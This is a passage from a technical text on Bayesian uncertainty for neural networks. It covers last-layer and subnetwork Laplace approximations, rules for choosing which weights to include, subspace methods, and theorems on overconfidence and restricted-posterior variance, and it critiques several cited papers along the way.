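The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises predictive variance at the training inputs, and the third, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learned Gaussian $q$ from the prior $p$, keeps $S$ from shrinking to zero. The sum is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. It splits over examples, so it can be trained on minibatches, whereas the exact marginal likelihood would need the whole dataset for every gradient.

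With the features fixed, the best $S$ in this objective is exactly the $\Sigma$ of the last-layer Laplace posterior for regression. The methods differ because gradients from the variance penalty also reach the earlier layers and change the features. Harrison and colleagues report that, in practice, the randomness of small-batch training kept the network from using flexible features to drive its own uncertainty to zero. They also describe a version for already trained networks that freezes the features and trains only the last layer.

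In classification, they keep a dense covariance for each class and drop the covariances between classes. The objective is then a looser bound, but it still needs no sampling. The overhead grows quadratically with the number of features. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) describes it as negligible for a layer with 64 features, but for ResNet-50 on ImageNet the dense blocks would take the 17 GB shown in the table above.

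## Posteriors over selected weights

Daxberger and colleagues place the Gaussian on any chosen subset of the weights, anywhere in the network, and call the method subnetwork inference. Their *Laplace Redux* treats the last-layer posterior as a special case of it. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which weights to include.

### Building the posterior

The method has four steps.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, or take a trained one, to obtain $\theta^*$.
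2. Select a set $\mathcal S$ of $S$ weights out of the $D$ in the network.
3. Compute the Gauss-Newton matrix for the selected weights only, with all correlations among them, and invert it.
4. Predict with the network linearised in the selected weights.

If $J_{\mathcal S}(x)$ denotes the columns of the Jacobian that belong to the selected weights, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$H_{\mathcal S} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_{\mathcal S,n}^\top \Lambda_n J_{\mathcal S,n} + \lambda_S I, \qquad f(x) \sim \mathcal N\bigl(f(x,\theta^*),\; J_{\mathcal S}(x)\,H_{\mathcal S}^{-1}J_{\mathcal S}(x)^\top\bigr),$$

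where $\lambda_S$ is a prior precision adjusted to the size of the subset. The other $D-S$ weights keep their trained values and still take part in every forward pass.

Weight pruning also selects a small subnetwork, but it sets the remaining weights to zero and aims to preserve accuracy. Subnetwork Laplace, which aims to preserve uncertainty, sets only the variances of the remaining weights to zero. Pruning partly motivated Daxberger and colleagues, who reasoned that if a small part of a network can preserve its accuracy, a small part might also preserve its uncertainty. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a weight can matter a great deal for the prediction and still be so well determined by the data that it adds little variance.

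The matrix $H_{\mathcal S}$ has $S^2$ entries and takes about $S^3$ operations to invert. For ResNet-18, the largest subnetwork that Daxberger and colleagues could handle had 42,438 weights, or 0.38% of the total. Its covariance takes 7.2 GB, about as much as 160 copies of the network. The covariance for a subnetwork of 1,000 weights takes 4 MB. Building the matrix takes more computation than inverting it. For 42,438 weights, adding one ten-class image to the matrix takes about $1.8\times10^{10}$ multiplications, so adding the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes about $9\times10^{14}$, roughly twelve times $S^3$.

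Choosing weights outside the last layer also reintroduces the Jacobian computation, which takes one backward pass per output for each image during both fitting and prediction. Daxberger and colleagues give this as the reason their method does not suit classification with very many classes, or segmentation, where every pixel has its own outputs.

Inverting $H_{\mathcal S}$ gives the covariance of the selected weights on the condition that all the others are exactly right. This is smaller than the covariance the same weights have within the full posterior, where the others can move to compensate. Take two weights with

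$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance of either weight is 1 if the other is fixed and 5.3 if the other can vary. An appendix to the subnetwork paper equates the covariance of the selected weights when the rest are fixed with their covariance when the rest can vary, which is correct only if the selected weights are uncorrelated with the rest. For the "final layer" baseline in the paper's one-dimensional regression example, Daxberger and colleagues computed the full covariance and discarded the entries for all other weights, so the baseline's weight variances are larger than those of an ordinary last-layer posterior with the same prior.

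### The Wasserstein rule

Ideally the selected weights would give predictions as close as possible to those of the full posterior. Daxberger and colleagues considered this aim too hard to work with directly and compared the two distributions over weights instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot make that comparison, because the restricted distribution puts all its probability on single values of the fixed weights. They therefore used the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, the least average squared distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two Gaussians with the same mean and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, it is

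$$W_2^2 = \mathrm{Tr}\Bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\bigl(\Sigma_2^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_2^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Bigr).$$

Here $\Sigma_1$ is $H^{-1}$, and $\Sigma_2$ is $H_{\mathcal S}^{-1}$ padded with zeros for the fixed weights. Finding the best subset under this formula is a combinatorial problem, since the value of keeping one weight depends on which others one keeps. Daxberger and colleagues simplify it by assuming that the weights are independent. If $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of weight $d$, and $m_d$ is 1 for a selected weight and 0 otherwise, both covariances become diagonal and

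$$W_2^2 = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\bigl(\sigma_d^2 + m_d\sigma_d^2 - 2m_d\sigma_d^2\bigr) = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\sigma_d^2\,(1-m_d).$$

The distance is just the total variance of the omitted weights. To minimise it, one keeps the $S$ weights with the largest marginal variances.

Exact marginal variances would require inverting the full matrix, so they have to be approximated. The approximation that requires the least computation takes the reciprocal of each diagonal entry of $H$, as in diagonal Laplace. Daxberger and colleagues defend using this approximation, which their method was meant to avoid, on the grounds that they assume independence only to select the weights and keep every correlation among those selected when they compute the posterior.

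### Rescaling the prior

Before any data arrive, the linearised network has a predictive variance of $\sum_d J_d(x)^2/\lambda$ for a single output. A subnetwork drops $D-S$ of the terms in this sum, so at the same $\lambda$ it starts with less variance. To restore the magnitude, Daxberger and colleagues replace the prior precision with

$$\lambda_S = \lambda\,\frac{S}{D}.$$

For the 42,438 weights selected from ResNet-18, this multiplies the prior variance by 263. The correction is exact on average for a subset picked uniformly at random, but it is too large when the selected weights have larger gradients than the rest, as they do under the rules described below.

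The formula also assumes a sensible $\lambda$ for the full network, which one usually cannot test because the full posterior is too expensive to compute. Daxberger and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, it is best to tune the prior precision on validation data using the subnetwork posterior itself. If the search range is unlimited, rescaling then changes only where the search starts. Rescaling does matter in comparisons that fix $\lambda$ in advance, because it can give a subnetwork a larger variance than the full posterior, which the original prior cannot do.

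### Dead units

The variance rule with diagonal Laplace variances failed on ResNet-18. Daxberger and colleagues found that it selected weights whose gradient was zero on every training input, which they attribute to dead ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,a)$, where $a$ is its summed input. If $a$ is negative for every training input, the unit outputs zero on all of them, so the weights leading into and out of it have no effect on the network's output on those inputs.

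Under diagonal Laplace, the variance of a weight is $1/(h_d+\lambda)$, where $h_d$ is its curvature from the data. This variance reaches its maximum, $1/\lambda$, only when $h_d=0$, so ranking weights by variance puts dead weights first. A subnetwork of dead weights adds no predictive variance on inputs like the training data. An unfamiliar input may switch a dead unit on, and the full posterior would then give a large variance.

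Faller and Martin (2025), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, found the same problem in small regression networks. With diagonal Laplace variances, the selected weights gave a predictive variance of exactly zero for every regression dataset and subset size they tried. In the network for one dataset, ENB, 93% of the weights had gradients close to zero, more than enough to fill any small subset.

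Daxberger and colleagues addressed this by estimating the variances with SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), which continues stochastic gradient descent from the trained weights and records how much each weight moves. A weight with no gradient barely moves, so it is not selected. This method requires some further training. It also follows the derivation less closely, because the spread of an optimiser's path depends on the learning rate and batch size and need not match the posterior variance in the Wasserstein distance.

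### Distance between weights and distance between predictions

Dead weights are the extreme case of a more general weakness of the Wasserstein distance, which depends on a weight's variance but not its gradient. The predictive variance $JH^{-1}J^\top$ multiplies the weight's variance by the square of the gradient, so a large change in a weight's distribution can leave every prediction unchanged.

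With independent weights the two criteria can be compared exactly. Take regression with one output and noise variance $\tau^2$, and let $q_d$ be the average squared gradient of the output with respect to weight $d$ over the $N$ training inputs. The curvature of the weight is $Nq_d/\tau^2$, so its posterior variance and its average contribution to the predictive variance are

$$\sigma_d^2 = \frac{1}{Nq_d/\tau^2+\lambda}, \qquad q_d\,\sigma_d^2 = \frac{q_d}{Nq_d/\tau^2+\lambda}.$$

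As $q_d$ grows, the posterior variance falls and the contribution rises. For $N=1{,}000$ and $\tau^2=\lambda=1$:

| Mean squared gradient $q_d$ | Posterior variance of the weight | Contribution to predictive variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00050 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.00099 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.00100 |

Under the independence assumption, then, ranking weights by diagonal Laplace variance puts them in exactly the wrong order for preserving predictions on data like the training set. In the last two rows, the contribution also levels off at $\tau^2/N$. Among weights that the data determine well, a tenfold difference in squared gradient therefore hardly matters, and correlations are the only possible reason to prefer one to another.

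Faller and Martin argue that restricted posteriors should be compared by their predictions from the start. Every linearised Laplace method has the same mean prediction, so these posteriors' predictions differ only in their covariance. Daxberger and colleagues did not take this approach because they considered it too difficult for general distributions, but for the linearised Gaussian it amounts to comparing two matrices.

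### Gradient-Laplace and Greedy-Laplace

Two rules that start from the predictive variance appeared in May 2026. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, call them Gradient-Laplace and Greedy-Laplace. (They write $k$ for the subset size $S$.)

Gradient-Laplace ranks the weights by $q_d$:

1. Choose a reference set of inputs, either the training set or a separate evaluation set.
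2. For each input, compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights, square every entry, and add the result to a running average.
3. Keep the $S$ weights with the largest averages.
4. Fit the full-covariance Gaussian over these weights.

In two-class classification, Raha and colleagues' implementation weights each example's squared gradient by $p_n(1-p_n)$, so examples that the network predicts with confidence hardly affect the ranking. With $M$ reference inputs, the procedure takes $O(\max\{MD,\; D\log D,\; NS^2\})$ operations for gradients, sorting and the selected block of the precision matrix. The first term is negligible if the reference set is the training set, because computing the posterior requires those gradients anyway. This count omits inverting the block, which adds $S^3$ operations and exceeds the $NS^2$ term once $S$ exceeds $N$, unless one inverts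 an equivalent $N\times N$ matrix instead.

Gradient-Laplace takes no account of correlations when it selects. If two weights have large but nearly identical gradients on all the data, it keeps both, although the second adds almost nothing. Greedy-Laplace tries to avoid such duplicates:

1. Use Gradient-Laplace to pick $2S$ candidates, and compute their block of the precision matrix $H$.
2. Find the candidate with the largest diagonal entry in the current matrix and add it to the subset.
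3. Remove its row and column, and subtract from what remains the part that the chosen weight accounts for. If the chosen weight is $s$, the matrix $\Omega$ of the candidates becomes $\Omega_{-s,-s} - \Omega_{-s,s}\,\Omega_{s,-s}/\Omega_{s,s}$, where $-s$ stands for all the other candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset has $S$ weights.

The matrix in step 3 is a Schur complement, the precision matrix of the remaining candidates after averaging over the chosen weight. Suppose two weights have identical gradients, each with a curvature of 1,000, and $\lambda=1$. Their block has 1,001 on the diagonal and 1,000 off it. Once the algorithm has chosen one, the diagonal entry of the other falls to $1{,}001-1{,}000^2/1{,}001\approx2$, so the algorithm will choose almost any other candidate before it. Leaving out the duplicate matters little, because including it would raise the predictive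 variance by only about 0.05%.

Raha and colleagues explain the rule differently. They note that the reciprocal of a diagonal entry of the precision matrix is a weight's variance given all the others, and say that the algorithm keeps the coordinates with the greatest variability. But step 2 selects the weight with the largest precision, which has the smallest conditional variance. The step makes better sense as a search for weights whose gradients are large and differ from those of the weights already chosen. Numerically, it is a pivoted Cholesky factorisation of the precision matrix, stopped after $S$ columns.

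Greedy-Laplace takes $O(\max\{ND,\; D\log D,\; NS^2,\; S^3\})$ operations. It stores a $2S\times 2S$ matrix, four times the size of the one it finally inverts. The experiments use a slightly larger pool of $2S+1{,}000$ candidates, capped at 30,000, where the matrix takes 3.6 GB.

Raha and colleagues prove that Gradient-Laplace is the best possible choice under certain assumptions about the gradients, and they test both rules against three existing subsets. Their Appendix B defines the "NeuralLinear" baseline as the last layer and "Last k" as the final $k$ parameters, ordered from the first layer to the last. The theoretical section instead gives "Last k" the indices 1 to $k$ in the same ordering, which would be the weights nearest the input. The code description agrees with the appendix, so the experiments appear to have used the weights nearest the output.

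"Subnet diagonal", their version of Daxberger and colleagues' method, keeps the $k$ weights with the smallest diagonal entries in the precision matrix. This is the diagonal Laplace rule, which Daxberger and colleagues used on small tabular problems but abandoned when they turned to ResNet-18. The baseline also uses the original prior precision, without the factor $S/D$. Because of the dead-unit problem, we would expect this baseline to do poorly on an image network, so a poor result there would be little evidence about selection with SWAG variances.

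### From weights to directions

A subset of weights is a restrictive kind of subspace. The posterior can vary along the axes of some weights and no others, even if the uncertainty that matters lies in a combination of many weights that change together. A more general restriction writes

$$\theta = \theta^* + P\mu,$$

where $P$ is a matrix with $D$ rows and $s$ columns, and the $s$ numbers in $\mu$ are the only uncertain quantities. Each column of $P$ is a direction in weight space. If every column contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the result is a weight subset. With the original Gaussian prior carried over to the subspace, the predictive covariance is

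$$J(x)P\,(P^\top H P)^{-1}P^\top J(x)^\top.$$

Storing a subset of weights takes less memory than storing general directions in weight space. In ResNet-18, a hundred general directions take up 4.5 GB, while a hundred selected weights require a list of their indices and a 40 KB covariance matrix.

Faller and Martin derive the $P$ that brings this covariance closest to that of the full posterior on a given set of inputs. Let $J_X$ be the stacked Jacobians of these inputs, and let $U_s$ hold the $s$ leading eigenvectors of the full predictive covariance $J_XH^{-1}J_X^\top$. The best directions are the columns of $H^{-1}J_X^\top U_s$, and they reproduce the $s$ largest components of the predictive covariance exactly. This formula requires the inverse of $H$, which the method is meant to avoid. In practice, they therefore use a KFAC or diagonal approximation for $H^{-1}$ and a sample of training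 inputs for $X$ to construct $P$. They then compute $P^\top HP$ with the exact Gauss-Newton matrix, since the result is small and can be accumulated in batches. The construction still decomposes a matrix with a row for every sampled input and class, so they tested on ten ImageNet classes instead of a thousand.

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, choose the directions from the curvature alone. Let $G$ be the Gauss-Newton matrix of the average loss per example, without the prior. They keep its $d$ leading eigenvectors, the directions in which the loss rises most steeply. The Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method for the largest eigenvalues, finds them from products of $G$ with a vector, and each product takes one forward and one backward pass per example. The matrix itself never has to exist in memory. Along the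 eigenvector with eigenvalue $\gamma_j$, the posterior variance is

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\gamma_j+\lambda}.$$

The components of the weights along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated under this posterior, so the argument about single weights holds without an independence assumption. In single-output regression, $\gamma_j$ is the mean squared gradient along direction $j$. The directions with the largest $\gamma_j$ contribute most to the average predictive variance on the training inputs, even though the weights vary least along them.

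The factor $\beta$ sets how heavily the data count. The ordinary posterior has $\beta=N/\tau^2$ in regression and $\beta=N$ in classification. Edeling and Coveney prefer to drop the $N$, so that the whole training set counts as much as one average example. This is a strong form of tempering, which weakens the likelihood to widen the posterior. According to Faller and Martin, Izmailov and colleagues had also found the untempered posterior too narrow in 2019, working with subspaces of at most ten directions.

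Edeling and Coveney choose $d$ in regression by adding one direction at a time, retuning $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood within the subspace, until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of held-out targets. On a one-dimensional problem with 50 training points, this took 31 directions with the ordinary scaling and 2 with theirs. They regard this as a strong argument for dropping the $N$, but the test is biased towards that result because the intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the weights, while the held-out targets also contain observation noise. Under the ordinary scaling, each well-determined direction adds about $\tau^2/N$ to the average variance. With 1,000 training points, 50 directions give a standard deviation of about $0.22\tau$, and an interval of ±2 standard deviations should contain about 35% of the noisy targets. Edeling and Coveney report about 40% for the linearised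 network. If they had included the noise variance in the intervals, as the regression formula prescribes, the shortfall would probably have been small.

Without the $N$, each well-determined direction adds about $\tau^2$, so two or three are enough to match the noise. But the intervals then stay equally wide however much data one collects, so they no longer measure epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. Dropping the $N$ also made a molecule generator, a recurrent network with 1.6 million weights, produce fewer valid molecules. Of 10,000 strings from the trained network, 8,692 were valid. With Edeling and Coveney's scaling the number fell to 6,863 for one direction and 4,435 for three, while the ordinary scaling left it almost unchanged. These figures come from sampling weights and running the original network, which Edeling and Coveney prefer to linearised prediction.

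Their method also gives each weight $i$ an activity score, $\sum_{j=1}^{d}\gamma_j\,p_{j,i}^2$, where $p_{j,i}$ is the weight's entry in the $j$-th eigenvector. If the sum ran over all eigenvectors, it would equal the $i$-th diagonal entry of $G$, which in single-output regression is the mean squared gradient that Gradient-Laplace uses. In a network of about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, the top 1,000 weights accounted for 95% of the total score over three directions. In the molecule generator, reaching 95% over two directions took 7.6% of the weights, or roughly 120,000. A full covariance over that many weights would take up 58 GB, whereas the two directions fit in 13 MB.

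## What has been proved

Theorems about restricted posteriors bound how confident a classifier can become far from its training data, how much variance a subset of the weights leaves out, and how well last-layer and full kernels fit data, as measured by likelihood. None of them is about calibration, so it takes an experiment to find out how often predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

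### Confidence far from the data

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the output is a matrix times the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf used this fact in 2019 to prove that such a classifier becomes arbitrarily confident far from the origin, assuming that no two classes have the same slope in any region. For almost any input $x$, as $\delta$ grows, the point $\delta x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on the logits change linearly with $\delta$ and the gaps between them grow without limit, so the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. Temperature scaling delays this but does not prevent it.

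Kristiadi and colleagues proved that in two-class problems a Gaussian over the last layer's weights puts a ceiling on this confidence. Let $w^*$ be the Gaussian's mean and $\Sigma$ its covariance. Once $\delta x$ is in its final region, the features are $\phi(\delta x) = \delta v + c$, where the vectors $v$ and $c$ no longer change. The logit then has mean $w^{*\top}(\delta v + c)$ and variance $(\delta v + c)^\top\Sigma(\delta v + c)$. Its mean and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to $\delta$, so their ratio settles at a constant. The probit formula divides the mean by $\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$. For large $\delta$ the 1 is negligible and $\delta$ cancels, which leaves

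$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\frac{|\text{mean}|}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}} = \frac{|w^{*\top}v|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v^\top\Sigma v}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w^*\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,e_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $e_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance. The limiting confidence is the logistic function of the middle expression. The right-hand side does not depend on $x$, so one ceiling below 1 holds in every direction.

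Far from the data, the limiting confidence is the share of plausible last layers that predict the same class. Compared with a very wide Gaussian, the logistic function is almost a step from 0 to 1, so the exact average over the Gaussian tends to $\Phi(r)$, where $r$ is the mean divided by the standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. The probit formula is close to this value for small $r$ (0.831 against 0.841 at $r=1$) and understates it for larger $r$ (0.992 against 0.999 at $r=3$).

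The theorem holds for any positive definite covariance $\Sigma$, and Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the Gaussian need not be a posterior. The result therefore supports having some variance on the last layer, whether or not it is the right variance. For a network without bias terms, the confidence rises towards its limit once $\delta x$ has reached the final region, so the bound also holds at finite distances in that region. With biases, the theorem covers only the limit. It does not apply to an image of a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, because that image is not far away in this sense.

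A similar ceiling holds for a Gaussian over all the weights. The two ceilings involve different quantities, so comparing the formulas does not reveal which is lower. The proof covers only two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues describe extending it to more as not straightforward, and for that case they rely on experiments with scaled-up noise images.

### How high the ceiling can be

For a Laplace approximation, $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the data's curvature plus $\lambda I$. If $h_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of that curvature, then $e_{\min}(\Sigma) = 1/(\lambda+h_{\max})$, and the ceiling is

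$$\sigma\!\left(\lVert w^*\rVert\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}(\lambda+h_{\max})}\right).$$

The curvature is a sum over training examples, so $h_{\max}$ generally grows with the dataset, and the ceiling moves towards 1.

Confidence that is provably bounded away from one may still be too close to one for a user to tell the difference. Consider a model with a single feature $\phi(x)=\max(0,x)$, with $w^*=3$ and $\lambda=1$, and suppose that about 220 training examples lie at $x=1$. The model gives each a probability of 0.953, so each adds about 0.045 to the curvature, for a total of 10. At a positive input $x$, the logit has mean $3x$ and standard deviation $x/\sqrt{11}$. As $x$ grows, the confidence tends to $\sigma(15.9)$, which is about one part in eight million below 1.

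A wider prior does not help here, because the data alone determine the weight. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the limit is still $\sigma(15.1)$. The prior matters in feature directions that the training data do not constrain. If the data had contributed no curvature, the limit would be 0.992 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.62 for $\lambda=0.01$. Whether a distant input gets low confidence therefore depends on whether its features point in such a direction.

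Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence never rises as the prior gets wider, and they bound it for an infinitely wide prior. As printed, their bound has $h_{\max}$ as a factor in the denominator, so that more curvature would lower the confidence. This cannot be right, since their own proof finds that the smallest variance tends to $1/h_{\max}$. The corrected bound is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{|w^{*\top}\phi|}{\sqrt{1+\pi\lVert\phi\rVert^2/(8h_{\max})}}\right),$$

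which rises towards the plain network's confidence as the curvature grows. A wide prior also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs, which is why they tuned it on a mixture of ordinary and out-of-distribution data.

### Infinitely many features

The ceiling on confidence stays above one half because the logit's variance grows only with the square of the distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows linearly, as the mean does. This holds for any finite number of ReLU features. A follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), proposes to remove the remaining overconfidence by adding infinitely many features to the network.

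The one-feature model is enough to see why infinity makes a difference. Add a random function made of features $\max(0,x-c)$, with one for every position $c$ beyond 1, and give each an independent random weight of unit variance density. None of them is active at the training data, so nothing changes there. At a point $x>1$, the added variance is

$$\int_1^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{(x-1)^3}{3}.$$

New features keep switching on as $x$ increases, so the variance grows with the cube of the distance and the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. In the example, the confidence is 95% at both $x=1$ and $x=10$, but it falls to 70% at $x=100$ and 52% at $x=10{,}000$. It tends to one half regardless of the size of the dataset. How quickly it falls depends on the scale of the added weights, which the user has to choose.

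### Restricted posteriors underestimate the variance

Raha and colleagues proved for regression that if one subset of weights contains another, the larger subset has at least as much average predictive variance. Since the whole network contains every subset, a restricted posterior's average variance is never greater than the full posterior's, however the weights were selected, and adding weights to a subset never widens the gap.

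Their average runs over inputs from the training distribution, and they replace sample averages by their large-sample limits. Let $\Gamma$ be the average of $g(x)g(x)^\top$ over that distribution, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and let $\Gamma_{\mathcal S}$ be its block for the subset. With noise variance $\tau^2$, the average variance is

$$V(\mathcal S) = \frac{\tau^2}{N}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Bigl[\Bigl(\Gamma_{\mathcal S}+\tfrac{\tau^2\lambda}{N}I\Bigr)^{-1}\Gamma_{\mathcal S}\Bigr] = \frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_i \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\tau^2\lambda/N},$$

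where the $\gamma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Gamma_{\mathcal S}$. The proof in the paper inverts the matrix for the larger subset block by block and checks that the extra terms are not negative.

A shorter argument gives a stronger result. For any positive definite $H$ and any gradient $g$,

$$g^\top H^{-1}g = \max_{v}\bigl(2g^\top v - v^\top H v\bigr).$$

Restricting the maximum to vectors $v$ that are zero outside the subset gives exactly the subset's predictive variance, which therefore cannot exceed the unrestricted maximum. The inequality holds at every input, for any finite dataset and for each logit of a classifier, with no assumption about how the data arose. Raha and colleagues also give a two-class version that divides the variance by the label noise $p(1-p)$ at each input, which does not change the ordering.

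Their formula still helps estimate how much variance a restriction loses. Each term in the sum is below 1, so a subset of $S$ weights has an average variance of at most $\tau^2S/N$. For 200 weights and 100,000 examples, this is at most 0.2% of the noise variance. In a regression problem with plentiful data, weight uncertainty this small barely affects the width of the intervals on ordinary inputs. A restriction can do visible harm there only if the full posterior has far more well-determined directions than the subset.

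In two-class problems the inequality carries over to confidence, because the restricted and full posteriors have the same mean logit. At equal prior precision, the plain network is at least as confident at every input as any restricted posterior, which is at least as confident as the full one. Lower confidence is not always better. In Immer and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the plain network had a much lower NLL than full linearised Laplace. Where the full posterior is too uncertain, losing some of its variance may help.

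Both this result and the theorem that Rich-BLL's variance is at least that of a plain last layer require the posteriors being compared to have the same prior precision $\lambda$. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each posterior can reverse the order of the variances.

### An example with two weights

Take a regression model with two weights and a single training example, at which the output's gradient is $(1,1)$. Let the noise variance and the prior precision both be 1. Then

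$$H = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

A subnetwork that keeps only the first weight has a posterior variance of $1/(1+1)=1/2$ for it. Daxberger and colleagues multiply the prior precision by the share of weights kept, which is one half here, and this raises the variance to $1/(1+\tfrac12)=2/3$. The predictive variance at four test inputs, described by their gradients, is as follows:

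| Test gradient | Full posterior | One weight | One weight, rescaled prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $(1,\tfrac12)$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $(1,-1)$ | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $(0,1)$ | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The training example constrains the sum of the two weights and leaves their difference as uncertain as under the prior. A test input with gradient $(1,-1)$ depends only on that difference, so the full posterior gives it three times the variance of the training input. If the second weight is fixed, the first cannot vary without changing the sum, so the data appear to constrain the difference as well. Rescaling the prior corrects the variance exactly in the direction of the training gradient, but the variance is then too large at $(1,\tfrac12)$, a third of the correct value at $(1,-1)$, and still zero for an input that depends only on the omitted weight.

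The one-weight posterior gives $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ the same variance for every prior precision $\lambda$, so a score based on that variance cannot distinguish the familiar input from the unfamiliar one.

More data increase the contrast. With a hundred copies of the training example, the full posterior and the single weight both give a variance of about 0.01 at $(1,1)$, agreeing to within 1%. At $(1,-1)$, the full posterior's variance is still 2, and the single weight's is about 200 times smaller. An average over inputs like the training data would show almost no gap in this model. The gap in Raha and colleagues' theorem is such an average, so a small value does not rule out a large loss on out-of-distribution inputs.

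### Which selection rule is best, and which is worst

Raha and colleagues ask which subset of $k$ weights comes closest to the full posterior's average variance. They prove that Gradient-Laplace, which keeps the weights with the largest mean squared gradients, selects the best subset with probability tending to 1 as the amount of data grows. Their "Subnet diagonal" rule selects the worst subset.

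This theorem assumes that $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix plus a matrix that is unchanged by any reordering of the weights. The off-diagonal entries of $\Gamma$ are then all equal, so every pair of different weights must have the same average product of gradients. Subsets of a given size therefore differ only in their diagonal entries. Larger diagonal entries give a larger average variance, so the best subset consists of the $k$ weights with the largest diagonal entries. The rest of the proof shows that, with enough data, choosing weights by their measured squared gradients gives the same subset as choosing by the large-sample limits, provided the values near the cutoff are not too close together.

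Raha and colleagues defend the symmetry assumption by citing theories of wide networks, in which neurons are interchangeable, and regularities that appear late in training. But the assumption is restrictive. The average product of two gradients cannot exceed the geometric mean of their average squares, so if just two weights have gradients that are nearly always zero, their average product is nearly zero. By symmetry, the average product for every other pair must also be nearly zero. A network with dead units therefore satisfies the assumption only if its weights are almost uncorrelated, and in that case the formula for single weights already favoured large gradients.

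The proof also needs $k^3\log p/N$ to shrink towards zero, where $k$ is the number of weights in the subset, $p$ is the number in the whole network, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The paper's largest image experiment uses a ResNet-110 with 1.73 million weights, 65 of them in the last layer. For a subset of 65 weights and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the ratio is about 79. It drops below 1 only for subsets of 15 weights or fewer, so the theorem is a poor guide to what happens at practical sizes.

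A further theorem assumes weak correlations instead of symmetry. In every row of $\Gamma$, the absolute off-diagonal entries must sum to less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the diagonal entry. Gradient-Laplace then does at least as well as Subnet diagonal if the $k$-th largest diagonal entry is more than $(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$ times the $k$-th smallest. If the $k$-th largest is also more than $(1+\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$ times the $(k+1)$-th largest, Gradient-Laplace does at least as well as every subset that shares no weights with its own.

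For $\epsilon=0.1$ the required factor is 1.22, which is a large jump between neighbours in a ranking of a million weights. In the ResNet-110, the average off-diagonal entry would have to be less than about $6\times10^{-8}$ of the diagonal. Raha and colleagues describe the subsets covered as a huge majority, but this is true only when $k^2$ is much smaller than $p$. In their regression network of 98,801 weights, about 90% of subsets of 100 weights are disjoint from a given subset of the same size, but for subsets of 500 weights the share is only 8%. For Greedy-Laplace, which was designed for correlated weights, they report experiments and leave the theory to future work.

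The verdict of "worst" applies to the version of Daxberger and colleagues' method that ranks weights by their diagonal Laplace variance. The proof does not cover the version for ResNet-18, which ranks weights by their SWAG variances, a measure of how much each weight moves in further training. The proof needs a rule that selects the weights with the smallest squared gradients, but the SWAG ranking passes over weights with no gradient.

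A simple model of training suggests that the SWAG ranking may even resemble that of Gradient-Laplace. Suppose that a weight has curvature $h$, that its gradient noise has variance proportional to $h$, and that gradient descent runs for $t$ steps from the minimum with a small learning rate $\eta$. The weight's variance along the path is then proportional to $1-e^{-2\eta h t}$, which rises with the curvature, and hence with the squared gradient, before it levels off. Real networks have correlated weights, and their noise need not follow this proportionality, so the model gives only a reason to expect the two versions to behave differently.

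The theorems also cover a rule's performance only on inputs like the training data. An unfamiliar input may activate a unit that was dead on the training data. Gradient-Laplace will have left out that unit's weights, and with them the variance that the full posterior assigns to them. Subnet diagonal, the worst rule on average, might have kept those weights.

### Model fit and the Bayes free energy

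All of these results take the full posterior as the standard. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, ICML 2026) compares the last-layer and full posteriors by how well each model fits data, measured by the Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood. A lower value means that the model gave the observed data a higher probability before being fitted to them.

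In the Gaussian-process form, let $K$ be the kernel matrix over the $N$ training inputs, $Y$ the targets and $m$ the prior mean at those inputs. The free energy is

$$F = \frac{\lambda}{2}(Y-m)^\top(K+\lambda\tau^2I)^{-1}(Y-m) + \frac12\log\det(K+\lambda\tau^2I) - \frac{N}{2}\log\frac{\lambda}{2\pi}.$$

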